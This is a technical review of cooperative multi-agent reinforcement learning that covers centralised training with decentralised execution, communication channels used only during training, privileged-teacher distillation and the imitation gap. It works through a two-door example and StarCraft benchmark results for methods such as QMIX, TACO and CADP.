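# Training-only communication, signalling through actions, and the social influence reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning

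## Agents that train together and act on local observations

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers usually train these agents in a simulator, where one program holds every agent's data and can share it freely among them. After training, each agent may have to rely on only its own sensors and memory. Researchers have tried several ways to cope with this loss of information. One is to let the agents exchange messages during training and then remove the channel. Another is to use ordinary actions as signals, since a teammate who sees an action can infer something from it. A related idea, the social influence reward, rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. Its proponents have suggested it as a way to get agents with conflicting interests to cooperate.

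### States, observations and histories

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and issues a number, the *reward*. A sequence of steps from a start to an end is an *episode*. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Learning consists of adjusting the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

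$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also estimate an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Neural networks usually represent both the policy and the values.

With several agents, the next state and the rewards depend on the *joint action*, the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. The agents also change their policies while they learn, so the best policy for each agent can change during training. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until that opponent changes its policy.

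Agents seldom see the whole state. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which may omit most of the relevant information, but it can partly compensate by remembering. Its *local history* $h_i$ consists of all its own observations and actions so far in the episode. *Decentralised execution* means that after training each agent chooses its actions from its local history alone, with a policy of the form $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. In practice, the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries over from step to step, is used in place of the full history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

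Popular test environments often don't show that difference. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained standard agents with and without memory on 37 widely used cooperative scenarios. All the learned policies depended on history to some degree, but only 43% needed memory to reach high returns. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle missing information.

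### Shared and separate rewards

When all agents receive the same reward, the standard model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents and a set of states, with a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
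- an observation function, which gives the probability of what each agent sees;
- a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, with a discount factor or a time limit.

A solution is a joint policy made up of one local policy per agent: $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The product means that the agents choose their actions independently given their histories.

That independence makes the problem hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that even with a handful of agents and a fixed time limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, and that the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time. A team that pooled all its observations at every step would avoid this difficulty, because it could be treated as one decision-maker and solved with single-agent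 methods.

A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, gives each agent $i$ its own reward function $R_i$. The game is fully cooperative if the rewards are identical, fully competitive if they always add up to a constant, as in chess, and mixed otherwise. Changing the rewards can change which behaviour is best, even if the environment stays the same. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources and receive a small penalty for every step. With a shared reward, the best plan is to divide the resources so that the agents finish quickly. With individual rewards, an agent can benefit from heading first for a resource close to the other agent, even though collecting all the resources then takes longer.

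The *collective return* of a mixed game is the sum of all agents' environmental rewards over an episode. A *sequential social dilemma* is a mixed game played over many steps in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Because their rewards are separate, agents in a mixed game may have a reason to hide or falsify what they know. An agent in a Dec-POMDP has no such reason, since anything that harms the others also harms it.

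### A game with two doors

A small Dec-POMDP shows the value of information to a team. One of two doors, numbered 1 and 2, is the right one, with equal probability. Agent A sees which door is right, but agent B, who does not, must choose a door or a safe option. Both agents receive the same reward, which is +1 if B chooses the right door, −1 for the wrong door, and +0.5 for the safe option.

If A can send B a message, B opens the right door and the team gets a reward of 1. If B has no information, opening either door gives an average reward of $\tfrac12(+1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0$, so B's best choice is the safe option, which gives the team 0.5, or 0.5 less than with the message.

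If a clue points to the right door with probability $q$, following it gives an average reward of $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. This is better than the safe option only when $q$ exceeds 0.75.

Three quantities from information theory measure such clues without reference to payoffs. Their values are in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

- *Entropy*, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, measures uncertainty about $X$. Two equally likely doors have an entropy of 1 bit; if one door has probability 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits.
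- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how far a distribution $p$ lies from a reference distribution $q$. From (0.9, 0.1) to the reference (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.53 bits; with the two swapped it is 0.74 bits, so the order matters.
- *Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A clue that is right 90% of the time reduces B's uncertainty about the doors from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits.

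Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The figure of 0.53 appears twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the probabilities after the clue and the probabilities before it. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, measures how much $X$ adds to a prediction of $Y$ when $Z$ is already known.

A clue can carry information without increasing the team's reward. A clue that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits, but following it would earn an average reward of only 0.4, so B still takes the safe option and the team gains nothing.

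### Extra information in training

*Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) lets the learning algorithm use anything the simulator can supply, while each agent's policy takes only its local history as input. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and applies it to any method that learns with central information or coordination unavailable at execution. The idea came into reinforcement learning from planning research and has older roots in the team decision theory of the 1950s, in which one solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member a part of the solution.

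In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, Wittner (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) as the most commonly used approach. Researchers favour it because both alternatives have serious drawbacks. Central control at execution needs a fast and reliable link to every agent, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially, so $N$ agents with ten actions each have $10^N$ combinations. Fully independent learning needs no link, but each agent experiences the others' learning as unexplained changes in the environment.

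A shared reward also makes it hard to assign credit and blame to individual agents. Suppose one agent walks away from a resource just as its teammate picks one up. Because the reward is positive, an independent learner may reinforce the first agent's mistake. A central algorithm has access to both actions and can assign credit more accurately. This requires a separate training phase, so CTDE does not help agents that must learn while deployed.

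One usual way of exploiting the extra information is a *centralised critic*. An actor-critic method trains two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates the value of the actor's choices. The centralised version of the critic takes in the joint history and the joint action, and the algorithm changes each agent's policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big].$$

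When the joint value is high, agent $i$ becomes more likely to repeat its own action after the same local history. All the agents' information enters through $Q$, but the policy $\pi_i$ still depends on $h_i$ alone. Engineers discard the critic when training ends. The method also extends to Markov games. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe et al., 2017) uses a separate centralised critic for each agent, so that rewards can differ or conflict.

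In the two-door game, giving the critic the right door's number improves the value estimates used to train B, but it gives B no extra information to act on. The critic correctly values the right door at +1, the wrong door at −1 and the safe option at 0.5. B's policy has no input that indicates which door is right, so the updates average over both cases, which gives 0 for either door and 0.5 for the safe option. B therefore learns to choose the safe option.

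The theoretical case for centralised critics is weaker than their reputation suggests. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that a critic based on the joint history gives the same expected policy update as separate critics based on local histories, but makes the updates noisier. They also showed that a critic given only the true state can be badly biased.

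Amato explains the bias with an older problem, Dec-Tiger, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for noisy clues before opening one. A state-only critic has a single value for "tiger on the left", whether the agents have heard nothing or have heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row. Listening therefore never appears to help, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. The same error can affect any action whose only benefit is information, including sending a message. A critic that takes both the history and the state as input avoids the bias.

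The other usual method works with action values. Each agent learns its own $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and during training the algorithm combines these into a joint value $Q_{tot}$, which it fits to the team's reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them up. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, introduced, uses a *mixing network* instead. A further network computes the mixing weights from the global state and keeps them non-negative, so that

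$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising an individual value can then never lower the joint value, so if every agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the team also picks the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. After training, the agents keep their own networks and no longer need the mixing network.

QMIX's extra flexibility over addition can change which actions agents choose. Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game in which one agent's first move selects a branch. One branch gives a reward of 7 whatever happens next. The other gives 8 if both agents choose the second of two actions, and at most 1 otherwise. VDN estimated the reward of 8 as 6.51, so its agents chose the branch worth 7, while QMIX represented the rewards accurately. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on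 what another does at the same moment. For example, if two agents receive 1 for pressing the same one of two buttons and 0 otherwise, no non-decreasing combination of individual values reproduces the rewards.

CTDE is a default approach, but it has not been proven better than the alternatives. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared nine methods, some fully centralized, some CTDE and some independent, and found that no group did best on every measure of return, task completion and coordination. In *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticize CTDE because the mixing network receives the global state but the agents' own networks see only local observations, even during training. They propose letting the agents communicate with each other while they learn.

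### When the agents can communicate

An *explicit channel* is a dedicated means of sending messages that do not themselves affect the environment. Designers can keep it open at all times. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave each agent a communication action alongside its ordinary one, with a narrow channel that stays open during execution. In one of their methods, messages are real numbers during training, which lets error gradients flow from the receiver back to the sender, and discrete during execution. One bit is enough for the two-door game, but the agents still have to discover what the bit means. This is hard because a useful message brings the sender no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly.

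In *training-only communication*, agents share a channel while they learn, and designers remove it before execution. Zhou and colleagues' agents exchange advice at first, and a penalty later gradually trains each policy to stop relying on the others' input. B then has only its local history when it faces the doors, and habits it formed while A was advising it may no longer suit its situation. Similarly, an agent that copies a better-informed teacher may lose return because it lacks the teacher's information. This loss is called the *imitation gap*.

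Without a channel, B may still be able to watch A. An *implicit signal* is an ordinary action, or its visible effect, from which another agent learns something it could not observe. Wittner compares this with ants that coordinate by leaving pheromones on the ground. Implicit signals need no bandwidth, but the receiver has to tell them from ordinary behaviour, and an action that also has to act as a signal may serve its original purpose less well. In the two-door game, a step by A towards door 2 could replace the message if B sees the step and has learned to connect it with the right door.

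## What a communication channel used only in training can add

Closing a channel changes the input to every policy that used it. While the channel is open, agent $i$ chooses its action from its local history and a message $m_i$, which depends on what the other agents have seen and done. Afterwards only the history remains:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, m_i)\ \text{in training}, \qquad \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\ \text{at execution}.$$

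In training-only communication, each agent's policy takes messages as input, so the agent spends part of its training acting on information it will later lack.

### Where the extra information goes

A centralised critic also uses the other agents' data, but only to evaluate actions, so discarding it does not change how any agent behaves.

A *privileged teacher* is a policy that acts on information the deployed agent won't have, such as the full state of the simulator. In distillation, a second policy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from its own observations. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), a student that saw only camera images and copied a full-state teacher learned faster at first than a policy trained with a full-state critic, but its performance levelled off lower. The paper suggests that the teacher may have relied on information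 missing from the images.

In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), a method by Foerster and colleagues, agents send real numbers as messages during training and keep the channel at execution. During training, a unit between the agents adds random noise to the sender's output, squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it directly to the receiver's network. At execution, the same unit sends 1 if the sender's output is positive and 0 otherwise. DIAL's agents therefore still receive messages at execution, though coarser ones, while agents with training-only communication have to act without any.

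### The channel cannot enlarge the set of executable policies

Let $\Pi$ be the set of joint policies in which every agent acts on its local history alone, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy. Whatever happens in training, the deployed team uses some member of $\Pi$, so its return cannot exceed

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the same limit in its definition of the learning problem. The learner may use policies that see the hidden state during training, but its target is still the best policy that depends only on history. A temporary channel can help only if it leads the agents to a better policy in $\Pi$ than they would have found without it, or to an equally good one sooner.

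Training can still store facts in a network's weights if they hold in every episode. If door 2 were always the right one in the two-door game, B could learn this from A's messages and use it after the channel closed. But the game picks the right door at random in each episode, so the weights cannot store the answer. B already learns to take the safe option without a channel, so a training-only channel adds nothing unless B can also learn something by watching A move.

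In harder problems, searching for a good policy can itself be the obstacle. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) describe a proven example in environments where the last $L$ observations and actions together determine the state. A learner that never sees the state may need on the order of $A^L$ samples, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions and $L = 10$, that is about a million. If the learner sees the state in training, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Both learners end up with policies based on history. The result concerns a single learner with access to the full state, and messages between agents often carry less information.

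### How training information can help the search

The idea of training agents with information they later give up goes back to Kraemer and Banerjee (2016), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning*, and to an earlier workshop paper, *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans* (2013). They compared training to a rehearsal, in which actors may use prompters and take breaks that they won't have on stage. In their method, an outside observer tells each agent the hidden state and the other agents' last actions. As with training-only communication, the agents must learn to act without the extra information, though this is not quite communication between agents because the observer does not pass on what the others observed.

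One of their test problems shows how this helps exploration. Two robots must turn until they face each other and then both declare that they are done. A robot can detect the other's infrared signal only when they are aligned and only one of them is emitting. The reward is 100 for declaring together in the right position, −100 for a wrong declaration, and −1 for every other action. Robots acting at random rarely turn, signal and declare in the right order, so they seldom discover that alignment is useful. If they can see the state, they learn this first, which gives them a reason to learn how to detect alignment without seeing the state.

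To obtain an executable policy, each agent learns the value of joint actions given both the state and its history, and then averages over what it cannot see:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_{s,\,a_-} P(s, a_- \mid h)\; Q(s, h, a, a_-).$$

Here $a_-$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $P(s, a_- \mid h)$ is the agent's prediction of the hidden information from its local history. The agents also sometimes choose actions to improve this prediction. On five test problems, the method usually came within 10% of the optimal value in fewer than 20,000 episodes, and agents that learned without rehearsal did much worse. It fell short of this on the three-step and five-step versions of the robot alignment problem, which was designed to be hard to explore, so the extra information did not fully solve that problem.

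Information available only in training can also improve credit assignment. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) studies a method that estimates how much better each recorded action was than the policy's average, then trains the policy to favour the better ones. The paper proves that estimates based on both state and history lead to the right objective, while estimates from history alone do not. Only the evaluator receives the state. Although the theorem does not cover messages, they could help similarly, because an agent that knows what its teammates saw can tell whether a bad result came from its own action or from the situation.

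Agents can also use a channel to agree on a joint plan. In the game that rewards two agents for pressing the same button, they earn 1 every time if A announces its button and B presses the same one. If A always presses button 1, B can learn to press it without being told, and the team still earns 1 after the channel closes. But if A picks a button at random in each episode, B needs the announcement, and without it the two match only half the time. Both teams score perfectly in training, so a researcher cannot tell from the score which team will still do well without the channel.

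### When local history can replace a message

An agent can do without a message $m_i$ if it can work out the contents from its own history $h_i$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) rely on this in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, where they train agents to reconstruct messages while gradually withdrawing the real ones. Exact reconstruction requires the conditional entropy $H(m_i \mid h_i)$ to be zero.

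This is more than the agent needs, because many details in a message make no difference to what it does. It is enough that the message adds nothing to a prediction of the agent's action once its history is known:

$$I(a_i; m_i \mid h_i) = 0.$$

The agent's policy is then the same with or without the message, at least for the histories that occur. For B, this quantity is 1 bit in the random version of the button game and zero in the version where A always presses button 1.

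In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) examined a related condition in a setting where a central expert sees every agent's observations and supervises agents that each see only their own. A problem arises when the expert chooses a different action for an agent because the others' observations have changed, while the agent's own observation has not. They proved that messages solve this problem if they differ whenever the expert's choice differs. If designers remove those messages, the agent has to use its own history to distinguish the same cases.

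### The imitation gap in the two-door game

Now suppose a teacher knows the right door and opens it, earning 1 every time, and B learns by copying. B sees the same thing in every episode, but the teacher opens door 1 in half of them and door 2 in the other half. If B gives the doors probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual training loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \log p_1 - \tfrac12 \log p_2.$$

This is smallest at $p_1 = p_2 = \tfrac12$. The teacher never takes the safe option, so B learns never to take it either. B opens a door at random and earns 0 on average, although it could have earned 0.5.

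The imitation gap, measured in return, is therefore 1. Half of it is unavoidable without knowing the door, since even the best local policy earns 0.5 less than the teacher. The other half comes from copying the teacher. More data would not help, because B has already minimised the loss exactly.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, who use the term for the difference between the two policies, proved that the student learns an average of the teacher's actions:

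$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s).$$

Kraemer and Banerjee's formula averages values over the hidden state instead of actions, which would lead B to the safe option.

A clue narrows the gap but doesn't close it until the clue is perfect. If a clue is right with probability $q$, the student follows it with probability $q$ and earns $(2q-1)^2$ on average:

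| Accuracy of B's clue | Teacher | Student copying the teacher | Best local policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no information) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B could instead always take the student policy's most probable action. This would raise its reward to 0.8 with the 90% clue, but with the 70% clue it would earn only 0.4, which is still less than the safe option gives.

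Copying a teacher can also make later learning harder. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, one door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a long unknown code. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it at once. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher without knowing this picks among the three unlocked doors at random and gets −2/3 on average. If it then switches to learning from rewards, it has to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance, so it would have done better to start without the teacher.

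The remedy in the two-door game is to give the teacher the goal of maximising what B will earn by copying it. The teacher should then take the safe option whichever door is right. Its own reward falls from 1 to 0.5, but B's rises from 0 to 0.5.

### When copying a privileged teacher works

In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) proved that copying leads to an optimal local policy if the student can reproduce every optimal teacher's actions exactly from what it sees. They call this condition *identifiability* and consider it unlikely to hold in practice. Without it, even a small remaining difference from the teacher can make the reward arbitrarily low.

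The problem appears in two small grid worlds, where each move earns −2, reaching the goal earns 20 and hitting a hazard earns −100. In Frozen Lake, the teacher knows where the ice is weak and crosses safely, earning 10.66. The student copies the teacher and crosses too, but it can't see the weak ice and earns −26.6 on average. It would have earned 4 by walking around the lake. In Tiger Door, the student could press a button to reveal what it can't see. The teacher already has this information and never presses the button, so the student doesn't learn to press it either. The teacher earns 6 and the student −54, while the best policy using only the student's observations earns 2. Copying therefore gives an agent no reason to gather information that its teacher already has.

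Their solution, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), repeats three steps. The agents collect experience, the algorithm adjusts the teacher to increase the student's expected reward, and the student copies the adjusted teacher. With exact updates, the process converges to an optimal local policy, provided that averaging some teacher's actions can produce one. A2D found the best local policy in both grid worlds. In a driving simulation where a child might run out from behind a parked truck, it learned more slowly than plain copying but avoided the collisions that plain copying caused.

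Sometimes designers cannot adjust the teacher. For this case Weihs and colleagues proposed ADVISOR, which decides from moment to moment whether the student should copy or learn from rewards. An auxiliary policy tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The method then gives imitation the weight

$$w = e^{-\alpha d},$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's choice and the prediction, and $\alpha$ is a setting that the designer chooses. Learning from rewards gets the remaining weight, $1 - w$. In the two-door game the prediction is no better than a coin toss, so $d$ is 0.69 nats. With $\alpha = 4$, imitation gets a weight of only 1/16, and B can learn the safe option from its rewards.

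Cai and colleagues showed that copying can fail even in a one-step problem with two states and two actions, whatever data the student learns from. They also showed that copying works efficiently under a condition they call a *deterministic filter*, in which the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state. An agent that knows its starting state can then track the state without seeing it directly.

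Real sensors are seldom that reliable, so Song and colleagues analysed an agent whose observations are misleading with a small probability $\delta$ at each step. If the environment changes predictably, earlier observations help to correct a bad one, and a student with enough memory loses only an amount proportional to $\delta$ by copying the teacher, however long the episode. If it changes at random, earlier observations may be useless, and the difference between the teacher's behaviour and any student's can grow with the number of steps, no matter how much the student remembers.

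Their experiments with simulated walking bodies mostly fit this analysis. When movement was deterministic, a student that queried the teacher about the situations the student itself reached did best on all three tasks, and it learned faster than reinforcement learning without a teacher. When the researchers added enough random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning without a teacher did best. Teachers trained with more motor noise than the student would face sometimes produced better students than teachers trained for the test conditions. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid body and slight for a dog-like one, probably because teachers trained with more noise act more alike in states that the student cannot tell apart.

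In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the teacher can be a team of communicating agents. In *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025) train such a team to anticipate losing its communication channel, while students that have no channel copy the teachers.

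## Methods that remove the channel before deployment

In the method of Wojtala and colleagues, the student agents never have a communication channel. Designers can also produce agents that act alone by teaching each one to predict the messages it will stop receiving, as in TACO, or by training agents to stop attending to one another, as in CADP. Researchers have tested all these methods on the same families of games.

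### The StarCraft and football benchmarks

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a fixed radius of it. The agent can move in four directions, attack an enemy, stop or do nothing. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units. The team earns reward for damaging enemies, and researchers usually report the percentage of battles it wins.

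Map names often describe the two armies. On 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. On corridor, six Zealots have to hold off 24 Zerglings.

Each SMAC map always starts from the same position, so a team can win by learning one fixed plan. A newer version, SMACv2, makes this harder by randomising the starting positions and, in its standard form, the unit types.

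In Google Research Football, agents control the attacking players in short scenarios, such as a counterattack, against scripted opponents. Zhou and colleagues note that each player's observation contains as much information as the global state, but in coordinates relative to that player.

Win rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues warn that results differ between versions of StarCraft, and Wojtala and colleagues shortened the SMAC battles to make them harder.

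### TACO: predicting the missing messages

Li and colleagues first tested what extra information helps a team during execution, using QMIX agents on MMM2, a SMAC map with ten allied units of three types. The full global state did not help. An average of the teammates' internal states helped a little, and an average weighted by relevance helped much more. The weighted average was also the easiest to predict from an agent's own history, since units that are relevant to each other are often close together and see similar things.

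TACO, short for "tacit cooperation", uses this weighted average as its message:

1. A recurrent network summarises agent $i$'s local history as a vector, written $h_i$ here.
2. An attention mechanism compares $h_i$ with each teammate's vector and computes weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The message is $v_i = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij} h_j$.
3. A small network predicts the message from $h_i$ alone. The prediction is $\hat v_i$.
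4. The agent receives a mixture of the two and uses it, together with $h_i$, to estimate its action values:

$$\bar v_i = \alpha \hat v_i + (1-\alpha) v_i.$$

The share $\alpha$ rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 over the course of training, so that by the end the agent receives only its own prediction. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(v_i, \hat v_i).$$

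The first term is QMIX's usual error in estimating the team's return. The second is the mean squared error of the predictions, multiplied by a weight $\beta$ that the designer sets. This second term trains both the network that generates the messages and the one that predicts them, so the messages become more predictable. Too large a $\beta$ made the agents worse at cooperating on MMM2, probably because a message is easiest to predict when it carries no information.

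On six SMAC maps, TACO performed about as well as QMIX with a permanently open attention channel, and on 5m_vs_6m it did better. It also beat the open channel on three SMACv2 maps, where Li and colleagues randomised positions but not unit types, and in three football scenarios. An agent with a channel can always ignore it, so the best policy with messages is at least as good as the best policy without them. Where TACO won, then, the open-channel agents had not learned to use their messages well. Li and colleagues ran each experiment four times and published learning curves but no table of final win rates, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

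A variant called TACO-Leap was used to test whether the transition has to be gradual. In TACO-Leap, $\alpha$ stays at 0 throughout training, and the agents switch to predicted messages only afterwards. On MMM2, the gradual version learned faster and performed better. This makes sense because agents in TACO-Leap never practise acting on imperfect predictions.

Li and colleagues expect TACO to fail when the agents' histories are unrelated, as they are in the two-door game. Suppose A's message is 0 for door 1 and 1 for door 2. B's history contains no clue, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is always 0.5. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, B receives 0.45 or 0.55 and can still tell which door is right. The difference disappears only when $\alpha$ reaches 1, which happens at the end of training under the usual schedule. In principle, an agent could therefore rely on the channel until almost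 the last step, even though most of its input comes from its own prediction.

### CADP: training agents to ignore one another

Zhou and colleagues call their method centralised advising and decentralised pruning (CADP). From its current observation, each agent computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a piece of advice $v_i$. The attention that agent $i$ pays to agent $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

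where $d$ is a scaling constant. The agent then receives the weighted advice $z_i = \sum_j c_{ij} v_j$ and combines it with its own history to estimate its action values. The sum includes the agent's own advice. If $c_{ii} = 1$, then $z_i = v_i$, and the agent can calculate its input without hearing from anyone.

The pruning loss pushes each agent towards this point:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \sum_i -\log c_{ii}.$$

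In a team of eight whose members attend equally to everyone, each agent contributes $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ to this loss. An agent that gives itself 99% of its attention contributes 0.01. (Zhou and colleagues write the loss as a KL divergence with the arguments in the opposite order. That version would be infinite whenever an agent paid any attention to a teammate, so the formula above is probably what they meant.)

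The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_p$, where $\lambda$ stays at 0 until a chosen step $T$. Zhou and colleagues set $T$ at about three-quarters of the way through training for StarCraft and three-fifths for football. The size of $\lambda$ hardly affected the final result unless $\lambda$ was very small.

In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, for example, the communicating team had learned after three million training steps to lure away the enemy's main force with one Zealot while the others defeated the remaining units. When the researchers cut the messages at that point, the decoy died quickly and the rest of the team failed to organise an attack. After another half million steps with the pruning loss, the agents carried out nearly the same plan without messages.

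Zhou and colleagues added CADP to VDN, QMIX, QPLEX (which combines action values more flexibly than the first two) and MAPPO (an actor-critic method with a centralised critic). The table gives percentage win rates without and with CADP, and their standard deviations over five trials. No agent received messages in these tests.

| Base method | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
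| VDN | 54 ± 9 → 66 ± 7 | 65 ± 32 → 72 ± 51 | 25 ± 18 → 85 ± 20 |
| QMIX | 43 ± 13 → 68 ± 8 | 70 ± 35 → 84 ± 3 | 24 ± 36 → 93 ± 3 |
| QPLEX | 57 ± 13 → 73 ± 4 | 20 ± 12 → 37 ± 36 | 8 ± 11 → 96 ± 2 |
| MAPPO | 85 ± 7 → 97 ± 3 | 96 ± 3 → 98 ± 2 | 35 ± 39 → 90 ± 16 |

All the averages rose, most on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the gains ranged from 55 to 88 percentage points. On corridor, the results varied too much to show a clear benefit for VDN or QPLEX. With QMIX, closing the channel after pruning lowered performance by at most one percentage point on each of the three maps.

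Communicating during training isn't enough to prepare agents to perform well without messages. Zhou and colleagues also trained agents with GACML and NDQ, two methods that reduce the number of messages without eliminating them, and then cut all communication. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the GACML agents won 32% of battles and the NDQ agents won none.

The football results are harder to explain because each player could already see the whole field. CADP still raised QMIX's success rate from 58% to 79% in one scenario and from 24% to 56% in another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exchanging advice does more than add observations. Alternatively, the extra layers may help by themselves, since the part that computes an agent's own advice remains after pruning.

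The experiments with $T$ leave this open. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, agents pruned from the very first step ended up about as good as agents pruned late. But the pruning loss takes time to work, so these agents could still exchange some advice early on. A fairer control would use the same network with every agent's attention fixed on itself from the start.

### Separate teachers and students

Earlier methods avoided pruning by training a separate student for each agent. In IGM-DA, the teachers receive the global state. In CTDS, the teachers receive their own observations with an unlimited field of view, and the students learn to match all of the teachers' action values. PTDE gives each teacher a summary of the global state tailored to that agent, then trains the students in a second stage. CTPDE also trains its students afterwards, to copy both the teacher's best action and its preferences among the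 others. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the CTDS students won 57% of battles and their teachers 69%. The IGM-DA students won 18% and their teachers 6%, so more information does not guarantee a good teacher.

Wojtala and colleagues train teachers and students at the same time. Their teacher network, POTIE, summarises each agent's history with a recurrent network. A transformer, a network built on attention, then takes all the summaries as input and adds a correction to each. The agents share their whole histories, whereas CADP's agents share only their current observations. The corrections start at zero, so the agents begin as ordinary QMIX agents and gradually learn to communicate.

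The students share one network, separate from the teachers', and each student sees only its local history $h_i$. At every step it learns to choose the action that its teacher rates highest, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_i(a_i^* \mid h_i), \qquad a_i^* = \arg\max_a Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a).$$

The teacher's value depends on the joint history $\mathbf{h}$, so this loss alone would produce the usual imitation gap. The complete method, DDCA (decentralised distillation of centralised agents), adds two corrections.

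One changes who collects the experience. At each step, either all the teachers act or all the students do, apart from occasional random moves. The probability that the teachers act is

$$p_t = \max\big(\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon^{\,t/t_0}\big),$$

which falls from 1 to a minimum $\varepsilon$ at step $t_0$. In one of the test tasks, Hallway, $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $t_0$ is 1.2 million steps. After 600,000 steps the students are already choosing 78% of the time. They therefore learn what to do in the situations that their own mistakes lead to.

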